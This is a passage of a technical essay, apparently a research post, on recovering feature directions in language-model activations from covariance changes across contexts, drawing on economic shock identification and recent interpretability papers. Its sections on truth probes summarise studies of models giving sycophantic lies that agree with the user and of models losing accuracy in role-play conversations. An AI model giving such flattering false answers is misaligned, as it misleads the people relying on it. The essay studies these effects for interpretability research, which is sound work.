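In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B change over the course of a text. At each token position, they took activations from many texts, scaled each activation x to length one, and estimated 1/tr(C²), where C is the average of xx' and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This measure of dimension equals n if the activations spread evenly over n perpendicular directions. It rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly flat when they shuffled the positions within each text.

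If token position is the context, changing variances would produce this as more coefficients become active later in the text. *Priors in Time* assumes fixed directions in its derivation and lets only the distribution of the coefficients change. But the measure could not have detected a rotation of the directions, because rotating all the activations at one position doesn't change tr(C²). It also mixes variances with means, because C is not centred. If the average of the unit-length activations has length r, the measure cannot exceed 1/r⁴, so a fall in r from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise that limit from about 4 to 16.

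Lubana and colleagues also found that the similarity between a token's activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier depends on the token's position, and that the preceding 500 activations account for up to 80 per cent of the variance at a token. These correlations between tokens don't violate the method's requirement that features be uncorrelated within a token, but they do mean that a long text contains fewer independent samples than tokens.

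In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) replace global directions with local ones. They divide the activation space of the same two models into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Each region k has its own mean and its own ten directions of variation, which are the columns of a matrix W_k. Its covariance matrix is W_kW_k' plus a diagonal noise matrix that all regions share. They fitted each version to 100 million activations. Some regions cover a theme such as films, and others cover a single word such as "National" in different settings.

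The fitted directions differ between regions, but this is weak evidence against a constant B. If ten features vary in the film region and ten others vary in the "National" region, the two W_k will span different spaces even though B is the same. To test whether B changes, one would have to compare the fitted model with one in which all regions share their directions. Comparing individual columns of the W_k would not settle the question, because each W_k is determined only up to a rotation, as Shafran and colleagues point out. Their regions steered the models better than SAE features in most settings, but that result used the regions' means.

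### Concepts that move

Several studies from 2026 report that context rearranges concepts. Two of them measured the concepts' positions, which reflect means rather than variances. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and into five others that drew attention to things such as the word's category or the feelings it evokes. In 23 models, changing the sentence moved different words' activations in different directions, and the first principal component explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance of these shifts.

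The shifts still pointed in fairly similar directions. The spread that Hu and colleagues report corresponds to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees from the average shift, compared with 90 degrees for unrelated directions. In x = Bs, the new sentence changes the coefficients s by different amounts for different words, which doesn't require B to change.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that the days of the week come in a scrambled order. They took the activations just before the model answered, averaged them for each day over many prompts, and compared the distances between the seven averages with the distances between days in the scrambled and usual orders. In Gemma-31B the rank correlation was 0.87 for the scrambled order and −0.03 for the usual one. A rule that placed the days in a tree produced a tree-like arrangement instead. When they replaced one day's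 activation with another's, the model answered with the other day's successor, so it uses the arrangement. Smaller models kept the usual order or formed no clear arrangement.

This effect is large, but it is again on means. David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds a new arrangement or reconfigures a stored one. Seven averages span at most six dimensions, and the same six directions could represent both orders with different coefficients.

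Changes in the mean can still make the features look correlated. A broad context such as "web pages" contains many narrower ones with different means, and subtracting a single average leaves those differences in the covariance matrix.

### Truth probes that reverse

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed conversations in which the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness or claim to be a god. The probe's readings reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The readings stayed roughly the same on general science questions in the same conversations.

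This looks more like a change in a coefficient than in a direction. If the conversation had rotated the "factual" direction, the general questions should have gone wrong too. The model's own answers also changed. After the conversation about chakras, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. A constant direction for something like "the answer to give in this role" would explain both results. It would less easily explain another of the paper's findings, that steering along a direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

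*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar reversal in early layers. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements sorted negated statements almost perfectly backwards, and in the middle layers it sorted them correctly. Constant directions could also produce this reversal. The early layers may represent whether the subject and predicate belong together, but not yet the effect of the "not".

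*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests truth probes across domains. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes for five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and ethics, mostly worked on each other's statements. They did little better than chance on lies told to agree with the user, scoring about 0.55 where chance is 0.5. But a single probe trained on all the domains worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist. A single B could contain both, with the domain-specific features varying only in their own domains.

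Probes can differ between contexts even if the writing directions don't. One standard probe, linear discriminant analysis, multiplies the difference between the averages of two classes by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the classes. If the classes differ by m_j in feature j, and that matrix is BΛ_kB', the probe is

Σ_k⁻¹Bm = Σ_j (m_j/λ_jk) a_j

where the sum on the right runs over features and a_j is the reading direction of feature j. The weights depend on the variances in the context. Suppose the target texts are one unit higher in both the cat and the happy feature. The probe is (1, 0.5) in a context where both variances are 1, and about (0.25, 0.44) in a context where they are 4 and 2. These probes are 34 degrees apart, although B is the same in both contexts.

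So the angle between two probes is a poor measure of whether B has changed. Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary cosine between probes explained only 56 per cent of the variation in how well a probe worked in another domain, while a version weighted by the covariance matrix explained 98 per cent.

There is also some evidence that the directions stay constant. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), concept detectors built from isolated tokens worked in running text in four models, with average scores of 0.82 to 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. About 58 per cent of the coordinates kept the sign they had for the concept, and the ones that flipped were small. This suggests that reading directions carry over at least roughly from isolated words to text, though good scores don't show that the directions are exactly the same.

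### The same direction can have different effects

The largest differences between contexts appear in studies of how a direction affects the output. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) calculated which small change to an activation would most favour a concept's words in the model's next prediction, for 50 concepts in four models and across different neutral texts. For most models, the best directions for the same concept in different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. When a direction calculated in one text was used in another, it kept less than 10 per cent of its alignment with the concept in early layers, and at most 40 per cent in later ones.

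These directions depend on how the later layers respond to a small change, and they are not columns of B. Because the later layers are nonlinear, their response also depends on the rest of the activation. The best direction for steering can therefore change while every writing direction stays the same, so a correctly identified writing direction may steer well in one context and badly in another.

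*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 22 SAE features for translation in Gemma 2 and 3 passed a strict test for recurring across languages, but only one had robust causal effects.

### Concepts on curves

Some concepts do not have a single direction even within one kind of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. The researchers averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance between these averages. Within that six-dimensional space, the averages form a twisted curve. Moving an activation to a different point on the curve changed where the model broke the line.

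If the activations that represent a count lie on a curve, the direction in which the activation moves when the count rises by one depends on the count. The direction then changes with the value of the concept, but not necessarily with the kind of text. Context would matter if different contexts contained different counts, as poems and legal prose do when their lines differ in length.

A simplified example shows what the method would do. Let the activation be (10 cos θ, 10 sin θ) plus noise, where θ is the only quantity that the model represents. In context 1 the values of θ are close to 0 degrees, and in context 2 they are close to 90. If the variance is about 1 along the curve and 0.1 across it, then

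Σ_1 = [0.1, 0; 0, 1] and Σ_2 = [1, 0; 0, 0.1]

The method reports two features, one along each axis, with growth factors of 10 and 0.1. The fit is exact and the factors are very different, but there is only one quantity. A third context with values close to 45 degrees has

Σ_3 = [0.55, −0.45; −0.45, 0.55]

The two supposed features have a correlation of −0.82 in this context, so no single B fits all three.

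Curves also matter for steering, because a straight path between two points on a curve leaves the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that represents the mean of a distribution of numbers on a curve. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made its predictions much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), a model had to answer questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the fitted curve moved its answers smoothly from one day to the next, but steering in a straight line did not.

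*Curveball Steering* (2026) finds that curvature depends on the concept in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that straight-line steering fails where the curvature is high. Constant directions may therefore approximate some features well and others in the same layer poorly.

### Scaling adds no information

Activations may have larger norms in one context than in another. Multiplying every activation in context k by c_k multiplies the variance of every feature there by c_k². This scaling doesn't help identify the features' directions, because it leaves the ratios between their growth factors unchanged. Volatility shared by all economic shocks doesn't help identify the shocks for the same reason.

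For the same reason, rescaling each context to a common average length does not change the reading directions. If the cat and happy features have growth factors of 4 and 2, tripling all the activations in the second context multiplies both factors by 9, to 36 and 18. A feature whose variance had not changed would then have a factor of 9, so a factor of 1 indicates an unchanged feature only if the contexts share a scale.

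Dividing each activation by its length is riskier, because the length depends on the features. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Linear Concepts* before clustering the activations. If the cat and happy coefficients are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the division gives them a correlation of −0.33. The activation is longer when both coefficients have the same sign, so the division shrinks those cases more. The correlation would be zero if the two writing directions were at right angles. With thousands of dimensions, any one pair of features should have little influence on the length, unless a few features dominate it.

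### Sorting by the features themselves

Sorting days by the size of the price change made uncorrelated shocks correlated, and sorting texts can do the same to features. If two features have independent, normally distributed coefficients with variance 1, and we keep only the texts in which the coefficients have a positive sum, the coefficients are negatively correlated in those texts, because a low value of one has to come with a higher value of the other. A classifier for formal text might select texts this way if both features contribute to its score.

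We can calculate the size of the effect from the sum and the difference of the two features, each divided by √2 so that its variance is 1. Keeping only the samples where the sum is positive reduces the sum's variance to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. The difference is independent of the sum, so its variance stays at 1. Each feature then has variance (0.36 + 1)/2 = 0.68, and their covariance is (0.36 − 1)/2 = −0.32.

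Now compare these texts with the unsorted ones, whose covariance matrix in these coordinates is the identity. The eigenvalues are 0.36 and 1, and the method returns the sum and the difference as its two features. Both are 45 degrees away from the true ones. The eigenvalues are clearly distinct, so a test for equal ratios would confirm the mistake. (Comparing the texts that were kept with those that were rejected would identify nothing, because both halves have the same covariance matrix.)

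A stricter cut-off on the same score gives a third context, but it doesn't expose the error:

| Texts kept | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference | Correlation of the two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum above its average | 0.36 | 1 | −0.47 |
| Sum more than one standard deviation above its average | 0.20 | 1 | −0.67 |

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated in every row, so one B fits all three contexts exactly, and it is the wrong one.

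### Contexts from outside the model

Sorting documents by source is safer. Someone decides to write a contract before choosing its words, so the source influences the features and does not depend on them. Labels that a person or classifier assigns after reading the text, such as tone or quality, are closer to the example above. A source can have the same problem if someone has already filtered it, as when moderators delete rude posts from a forum.

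The greatest risk comes from contexts based on the model's own activations or outputs. *From Directions to Regions* bases its regions on activations, using a fitting procedure that assigns each activation to the region that explains it best. Ying and colleagues selected their set of sycophantic lies by output, keeping the questions on which the model changed its answer to agree with the user. Both choices make sense for their own purposes, but neither would give trustworthy contexts for this method.

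Distribution shift, a change in the kind of text a model receives, is a natural source of outside contexts. It can make a probe trained on one kind of text fail on another, but here it supplies the changes in variance, as long as the model's weights stay the same. Further training changes the weights. Ying and colleagues found that factual-truth probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B but only 0.62 in the chat version, and they attribute the drop to a change in the geometry of truth. Treating the two versions as two contexts would repeat the mistake of treating the periods before and after Mexico's upgrade as two regimes of one economy.

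Two languages make convenient contexts, but only if the model uses the same features in both. Specht and colleagues clustered activations from English and Mandarin text and found that the two languages shared concepts most in Qwen, less in Llama, and not at all in GPT-2. Many features in GPT-2 might therefore vary in only one of the two languages, and the method could not separate those features from each other.

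*Multi-context principal component analysis* (Wang, Bhate and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full procedure than any method in the previous section, but the searches described there missed it. The method fits Σ_k = BΛ_kB' with directions that need not be at right angles. One application uses language-model activations for the word "human" in Project Gutenberg books. The ten contexts are science and fiction in each of five twenty-year periods from 1800 to 1900. One direction, which Wang, Bhate and colleagues interpret as questioning the essence of humanity, varies in fiction from 1800 to 1820 and then in science from 1820 to 1840.

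The design has two strengths. Genre and date don't depend on the model's activations, and using a single word removes differences in vocabulary. But Wang and colleagues assume the directions are constant, and interpreting the results as intellectual history doesn't test that assumption.

### What more contexts can expose

One can use a third context as a test by estimating B from the other two and checking whether B⁻¹Σ_3(B⁻¹)' is diagonal. In a check on measurements of three groups of iris flowers, Chen and Seghouane use the logarithm of the ratio of the product of the diagonal entries to the determinant, which is zero only when the matrix is diagonal. In the example of the curve, it is 1.1 for the third context. Sampling noise keeps it above zero even when a single B is correct for all three contexts, so it has to be compared with the values that noise alone would produce.

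A failure of this test doesn't show which context violates the model. Suppose two contexts come from document sources and satisfy the model, and a third comes from sorting by the sum of two features. Every pair of contexts still has a B that fits it exactly, so the test can't identify the third as the one that violates the model. Adding a fourth context that satisfies the model can identify it, because a single B then fits the remaining three contexts only when the sorted one is left out.

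This fails if the faulty contexts share the same fault, as those in the table do. Contexts defined by unrelated properties, such as genre, date and position in the text, are less likely to share a fault than contexts defined by different cut-offs on a single score.

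## What is recovered when features are correlated or drive one another?

Choosing contexts by document source avoids creating correlations between features, but it doesn't remove the correlations already in the text. For example, passages about December often mention Christmas, and legal writing tends to be formal. The lemma assumes that features are uncorrelated within every context. When they aren't, the directions the method returns depend on how a change of context affects the features.

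### Why shocks are uncorrelated and features are not

For economists, the assumption that shocks are uncorrelated follows from the definition of a shock. If two supposed shocks are correlated, like the changes in spending and interest rates in Ramey's war example, an economist can treat their common cause, the war, as the shock. The economist can always go back another step, for example by treating rainfall as the shock if rainfall caused the war.

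That doesn't help someone find the "December" feature, because the common cause of "December" and "Christmas" is something else. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied such correlations in a setting where the features are known. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each passage of a text collection, and trained small autoencoders to compress these records. The correlations between the names of the months follow the calendar, and the autoencoders arranged the months' directions in a circle. The directions of seasonal words such as "Christmas" line up with those of the months in which they occur.

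Zheng and colleagues assume that concepts are independent within each class. Their example is that wings and feathers are related in general but independent among birds. Contexts for a language model are usually much broader than "bird". Suppose that wings and feathers each appear in 60 per cent of passages about birds, independently, and nowhere else. The two features then have a correlation of 0.57 in a context where 10 per cent of passages are about birds, and 0.43 in one where half are. The method would return the sum and the difference of the two features, whose variances grow by factors of 3.4 and 5 from the first context to the second. Further contexts with other shares of bird passages would fit these directions exactly, so adding them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

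Correlated features are also a problem for SAEs. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes artificial data with five features, the first of which is correlated with each of the other four. If the SAE allows too few active entries, its directions for the other four features each include some of the first feature's direction. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports a level of co-occurrence above which its SAE training algorithm stops recovering the features.

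### When one feature drives another

Suppose that 90 per cent of legal passages are formal, compared with 40 per cent of other passages. Let s₁ be 1 for a legal passage and 0 otherwise, and let s₂ do the same for a formal one. After subtracting the averages,

s₁ = ε₁

s₂ = 0.5s₁ + ε₂

The 0.5 is the difference between 90 and 40 per cent. The disturbance ε₂ is the part of formality that the legal feature doesn't predict, so ε₁ and ε₂ are uncorrelated even though s₁ and s₂ are correlated. If 1 per cent of passages are legal in one context and 20 per cent are in another, the variance of ε₁ grows by a factor of 16 from the first to the second and that of ε₂ falls by 12 per cent, but the coefficient linking the features is still 0.5.

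The activation is

x = s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ = ε₁(b₁ + 0.5b₂) + ε₂b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are the features' writing directions. The disturbances meet the lemma's conditions, so the method identifies the directions that multiply them, b₁ + 0.5b₂ and b₂. If b₁ and b₂ are at right angles and of length one, the first result is 27 degrees away from b₁.

A version with round numbers is easy to check by hand. Let b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), and let the variances of the disturbances be (1, 1) in one context and (4, 2) in another. Then

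Σ_1 = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1.25] and Σ_2 = [4, 2; 2, 3]

Solving the generalised eigenvalue problem gives the reading directions (1, 0), with λ = 4, and (−0.5, 1), with λ = 2. Multiplying them by Σ_1 gives the writing directions (1, 0.5) and (0, 1).

So the method recovers the correct reading direction for the legal feature and the correct writing direction for the formal feature, but gets the other two directions wrong. In general, the reading direction is correct for a feature that no other feature drives, and the writing direction is correct for a feature that drives no others. A probe built from the method's output could therefore measure the legal feature perfectly, but steering with the matching writing direction would also change formality.

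An economist would want b₁ + 0.5b₂. In Ramey's equations, the residuals x may respond to each other as well as to the shocks s, so that x = Lx + Ωs, where L holds the residuals' responses to each other and Ω holds the direct effects of the shocks. Solving for x gives the impact matrix B = (I − L)⁻¹Ω, which includes all the knock-on effects within the period. In the market example, a demand shock raises the price, and the higher price raises the quantity supplied. Someone who asks what a demand shock does to the market wants to know both effects.

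An interpretability researcher who wants to change only the legal feature needs b₁. Adding b₁ to an activation does not change the formal feature at that layer, because the network has already computed it. Adding b₁ + 0.5b₂ changes both features in their usual proportion, which may sometimes be preferable, but b₁ + 0.5b₂ isn't the direction of the legal feature.

The size of the error depends on how many features are driven, how strongly, and the angles between their writing directions. If a topic feature drove 20 others, each with a weight of 0.5, and all the directions were at right angles, its estimated writing direction would be 66 degrees from the true one. With the cat and happy directions from earlier sections in place of b₁ and b₂, the error would be 17 degrees instead of 27, because those two directions point partly the same way. Prieto and colleagues' results suggest that such overlap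 may be common among related features.

Adding contexts that change only the variances of the disturbances doesn't reveal the error, just as it doesn't when demand and supply shocks are fixed mixtures of the same disturbances. Revealing it requires contexts in which the link between the features is different.

Researchers could create such contexts by collecting informal legal text, such as forum posts about tenancy disputes, and formal text on other subjects. They would then balance the collection so that the same share of legal and non-legal passages is formal. The two features would then be uncorrelated, and two balanced contexts with different growth factors would identify b₁ and b₂. But the researchers would have to know in advance which features to balance.

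### When contexts rescale the features themselves

A context might instead make a whole feature stronger or weaker, including the part that another feature drives. Suppose the second context doubles the legal coefficient s₁ and leaves s₂ alone. The correlation between the features is still 0.45, whereas quadrupling the variance of ε₁ would have raised it to 0.71. With b₁ and b₂ at right angles, the covariance matrices are now

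Σ_1 = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1.25] and Σ_2 = [4, 1; 1, 1.25]

The ordinary method returns writing directions that are 10 degrees from b₁ and 16 degrees from b₂. This time a third context can reveal the error, because if it doubles s₂ and leaves s₁ unchanged, the two supposed features have a correlation of −0.27 there.

Xu and colleagues prove that covariances can still identify B in this case. Let R be the covariance matrix of the features before rescaling, and let D_k be a diagonal matrix whose entries are the scales of the features in context k. Then

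Σ_k = B D_k R D_k B'

If R is diagonal, this reduces to the uncorrelated model. Otherwise the proof uses the fact that rescaling two features by positive numbers doesn't change their correlation:

1. Suppose a rival model with other directions also fits every context, again with fixed correlations. Each of its features is a weighted sum of the true ones, with the same weights in every context.
2. Take two rival features. Their squared correlation is the same in every context. Write it in terms of the true features' scales c₁, …, c_d and multiply out the fraction. The result is an equation in which every term is a fixed coefficient times a product of four scales, such as c₁⁴ or c₁²c₂c₃.
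3. With d features there are (d + 3 choose 4) such products. If there are at least that many contexts and their scales are varied enough, the equation can hold in all of them only if every coefficient is zero.
4. The coefficient of c_j⁴ contains the squared weights of true feature j in the two rival features, multiplied by one minus their squared correlation. That last factor isn't zero, so at least one of the weights must be. Each true feature therefore appears in only one rival feature, which means that the rival features are the true ones up to scale and order.

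This takes 70 contexts for five features, but about 12 trillion for 4,096. Xu and colleagues call the number a worst case and describe the condition as sufficient but not necessary. With the correlations as extra unknowns, it takes three contexts instead of two to have as many equations as unknowns, however many features there are. Having enough equations is necessary for recovery but not sufficient, so the true minimum could be anywhere from three up to the theorem's number.

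Xu and colleagues' algorithm searches for the B, R and D_k that minimize the sum of squared differences between the matrices B D_k R D_k B' and the measured covariances. The search can stop at a poor solution, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the best fit. They tested it on simulated data with 5,000 observations per context and about two causal links per feature. The scores are average correlations between the recovered and true features.

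| Features | Contexts the theorem asks for | Contexts simulated | Xu and colleagues' method | Joint diagonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.814 |
| 10 | 715 | 10 | 0.998 | 0.820 |
| 20 | 8,855 | 40 | 0.998 | 0.835 |

Having as many contexts as features can therefore be enough when the scales are random, though nobody has tried this with thousands of features. In simulations with uncorrelated features, the new method, which allows for correlation, scored slightly lower than joint diagonalisation (0.994 against 1.000). Its score fell to 0.900 with 10 correlated features, 20 contexts and only 200 observations in each context.

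The method is more sensitive to violations of its main assumptions. Xu and colleagues added random changes to the correlations between features from one context to the next. Changes with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduced the score from 1.00 to 0.98, but a standard deviation of 0.2 reduced it to 0.52. Letting the directions drift had a similar effect. In the wings and feathers example, the correlation changed by 0.14 when the share of bird passages rose from 10 to 50 per cent, so text could easily produce changes large enough to do harm.

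Their real data are brain scans of 565 people at rest. Each person is a context, with 261 measurements of 264 brain regions. They looked for five components, for which the theorem requires only 70 contexts. Some of the components they found are strongly correlated, one pair at 0.96, while joint diagonalisation returned components that were almost uncorrelated, as it is designed to do. When they repeated the analysis on 20 resampled datasets, the components had an average correlation of 0.88 with the original ones. This suggests the result is fairly stable, but it can't show that the strong correlations are real, because no one knows the true components of a brain scan.

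### Contexts as interventions

Causal representation learning is the study of recovering hidden variables and the causal links between them from data that mix them. Much of this work uses data from several environments, which correspond to contexts, and treats each environment as an intervention on the hidden variables. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, while a soft one only changes how the variable depends on them. Xu and colleagues describe their rescaling as a soft intervention on every variable at once.

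Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, allow both the links and the disturbances to change. In context k,

s = L_k s + ε

where L_k holds the strengths of the links. The same links must exist in every context, but their strengths have to vary. Jin and Syrgkanis use more than covariances, since they assume that the disturbances are independent, that at most one is Gaussian and that no two have the same distribution. They prove that d sufficiently varied contexts then identify which features drive which. The features themselves remain partly ambiguous.

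To see why, suppose the legal feature s₁ drives the formal feature s₂ with strength w_k in context k, so that s₂ = w_k s₁ + ε₂. For some number c, define a rival "formal" feature as s₂ + cs₁. This equals (w_k + c)s₁ + ε₂, so the legal feature drives it too, with strength w_k + c. The activations stay the same if the legal feature's writing direction changes from b₁ to b₁ − cb₂. The data therefore identify b₂, but they determine b₁ only up to adding a multiple of b₂. They also determine how much the link's strength changes between contexts, but not its value in any one context. A context without the link, such as one created by a hard intervention on the formal feature, would settle this.

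Some features can be recovered without this ambiguity. Suppose the formal feature drives a third feature, sentence length, which the legal feature affects only through formality. Replacing s₂ by s₂ + cs₁ would then require a direct link from "legal" to sentence length, which the data rule out. In general, a feature can't be separated from one of its causes if that cause also directly drives everything the feature drives. A feature that drives nothing always meets this condition, so some ambiguity remains in any set of linked features. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that no method can remove it under their assumptions.

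In simulations with 5 to 10 hidden variables, their algorithm recovered the complete set of links in about 80 per cent of cases. In one model they examined in detail, errors were small for variables without the ambiguity and much larger for those with it, as the theorem predicts.

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, need far fewer contexts because their interventions are more drastic. One context leaves every feature on, and each of the others switches some features off completely, so that they have no variance. For any two features, one context must have the first off and the second on, and another must have the reverse. The number of contexts needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

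Suppose there are six features and four contexts, and each feature is on in a different pair of contexts. Three features are then on in each context, so the activations in that context fill a three-dimensional space. The spaces for contexts 1 and 2 share only one line, the writing direction of the feature that is on in both. The other five directions can be found in the same way. By the same counting, 15 such contexts would be enough for 4,096 features. Lee and colleagues prove that which features are off can be worked out from the dimensions of the shared spaces, so it doesn't have to be known in advance.

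This step finds B even when the features drive one another. Lee and colleagues then find the links from two datasets in which every feature is on but each disturbance's variance differs by a different factor. They solve Rigobon's generalised eigenvalue problem for the features instead of the raw measurements. In the legal and formal example, the solutions are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). Because B is already known, the −0.5 gives the strength of the link.

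Ordinary text is unlikely to meet these conditions. A feature for Python keywords may well be off throughout a collection of nineteenth-century novels, but the theorem requires contexts that together separate every pair of features. In each context, the activations must also lie in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features, apart from sampling error. The result is more useful as a guide to choosing contexts, because one context in which many features are completely absent can help more than several in which they are only rarer.

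Researchers have started to apply causal representation learning to language models. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) models both immediate and delayed links between concepts, as a structural VAR does. It reports interpretable patterns in real activations, but it tested whether the method recovers the correct links only on synthetic data, where those links are known.

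The links between features in a network also need not run in the same direction as causes in the world. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that text is generated from hidden concepts, which may be causally related in any way. They prove that, under certain conditions, the representation from which a model predicts the next token is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text so far. If this is right, the features reflect inferences from the text. Rain causes wet streets, but a mention of wet streets makes rain more probable, so the "wet streets" feature could drive the "rain" feature.

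### What does a change of context change?

Before applying these results, researchers need to know whether changing the context rescales the disturbances, the features, or the links between them. They could check this for a few features that they can already measure with reliable probes. The table illustrates this check for the legal and formal features, starting with disturbances of variance one. The slope is from regressing the formal coefficient on the legal one.

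| Change from the first context | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Disturbance ε₁ doubles | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Legal feature s₁ doubles | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Link rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

If the slope stays constant, the ordinary method works but returns total effects. If the correlation stays constant, Xu and colleagues' method is the better choice. If both change, the links between features may be changing, and some ambiguity will probably remain however many contexts there are.

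Whether the disturbances or the links between features change probably depends on which contexts are compared. Changing the proportion of legal documents changes the disturbances but not the link. The link probably does differ between contracts and courtroom novels, because legal passages in novels are often dialogue. A single pair of contexts could also differ in the disturbances of some features and the links between others, so checking two features gives little evidence about the rest.

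## What if there are more features than dimensions, and what do sparsity and neurons add?

An SVAR has as many shocks as variables, so B is square and can have an inverse. If a language model uses superposition, m is greater than d and B has no inverse. The covariance equation still holds, and writing it out shows what each feature contributes:

Σ_k = λ_1k b₁b₁' + λ_2k b₂b₂' + … + λ_mk b_m b_m'

Each feature adds to the activation covariance a rank-one matrix, b_j b_j', multiplied by the feature's variance in that context. The matrices are the same in every context, and only the variances change.

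The procedure for square B fails at the whitening step. Whitening made the writing directions perpendicular, so a single rotation could make every covariance matrix diagonal. At most d vectors can be perpendicular in d dimensions, so when there are m > d features, generally no such rotation exists. The eigenvalue calculation for two contexts still returns d directions, but they are usually mixtures of features.

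### Stacking the covariance matrices

Stacking the K covariance matrices gives a d × d × K array, or three-way tensor. The task is then to split this tensor into m terms, each built from one writing direction and one variance path. Such a split is often unique, whereas splitting a single matrix into more than one rank-one term never is, because of the rotation problem.

Joseph Kruskal proved a sufficient condition for uniqueness in 1977. It uses the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest number r such that every set of r columns is linearly independent. Let P be the matrix whose columns are the variance paths, and let k_B and k_P be the k-ranks of B and P. The split into m terms is unique, up to order and scale, if

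2k_B + k_P ≥ 2m + 2

B counts twice because each writing direction appears twice in b_j b_j'. If B is square and invertible, k_B = m = d, and the condition reduces to k_P ≥ 2, meaning no two variance paths are proportional. This is the lemma's condition for identifying every direction.

With more features than dimensions, k_B is at most d, so meeting the condition requires more independence among the variance paths. Suppose that every set of d directions is independent, that there are at least m contexts, and that the variance paths are independent. Then k_B = d and k_P = m, and the condition becomes m ≤ 2d − 2. With 4,096 dimensions, up to 8,190 directions could be identified. If there are fewer contexts than features, k_P is at most K and the limit falls to d − 1 + K/2. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 contexts, the limit would be 4,145 features, only 49 more than the number of dimensions.

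The smallest case has d = 3 and m = 4, with writing directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Any three of these are linearly independent, so k_B = 3. In each of four contexts, a different feature has variance 2 and the others have variance 1. The four variance paths are linearly independent, so k_P = 4. Both sides of Kruskal's inequality equal 10, so the condition just holds.

To see that the answer really is unique, consider all weighted sums of the four covariance matrices. Because the paths are independent, these are all the matrices of the form

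α₁b₁b₁' + α₂b₂b₂' + α₃b₃b₃' + α₄b₄b₄'

The first three terms affect only the diagonal, and the fourth adds α₄ to every entry, so every off-diagonal entry equals α₄. A rank-one matrix cc' has this form only if c₁c₂ = c₁c₃ = c₂c₃. If these products are zero, c lies along one of the three axes; otherwise, c₁ = c₂ = c₃. The only possible directions are therefore the four true ones. With five features and five contexts, however, the weighted sums fill five of the six dimensions of symmetric 3 × 3 matrices, and infinitely many directions c fit.

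### A looser bound

The same reasoning gives a looser bound in higher dimensions. If there are at least m contexts with independent variance paths, the directions are identified as long as no other weighted sum of the matrices b_j b_j' has rank one. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, but a rank-one matrix has only d free numbers, so requiring rank one imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions. A weighted sum of m terms has m − 1 free numbers apart from its overall scale. If m is no more than d(d − 1)/2, there are more conditions than free numbers, so for directions in general position no other weighted sum has rank one. This result can be proved with algebraic geometry, and engineers use such bounds for underdetermined source separation, where there are more voices than microphones.

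| Dimensions d | Kruskal's limit, 2d − 2 | Generic limit, d(d − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 18 | 45 |
| 4,096 | 8,190 | 8.4 million |

Kruskal's condition applies to any directions and paths that satisfy it, whereas the generic limit has exceptions, such as directions arranged in special patterns. Both limits in the table require at least as many contexts as features. Superposition alone therefore doesn't rule out identification, but it means these theorems require many more different contexts.

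### When only a few features change

Kruskal's theorem applies either to all the features or to none, so if two features have the same variance path, k_P falls to 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee for any direction. This could be a serious limitation, because the variance of most features might not change across a given set of contexts.

Subtracting covariance matrices avoids the problem of having more features than dimensions. The unchanged features cancel in Σ_2 − Σ_1 and Σ_3 − Σ_1, however many there are. If at most d features change and their directions are linearly independent, the two differences have the same form as two covariance matrices with an ordinary B, except that some variances may be negative. The generalised eigenvalue problem then identifies the changed features if the ratio of the two variance changes is different for each feature.

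For example, add a "formal" feature with direction (0, 1) to the cat and happy features, so that three features share two dimensions. Let the variances of cat, happy and formal be (1, 1, 1), (4, 2, 1) and (2, 5, 1) in three contexts. The differences are

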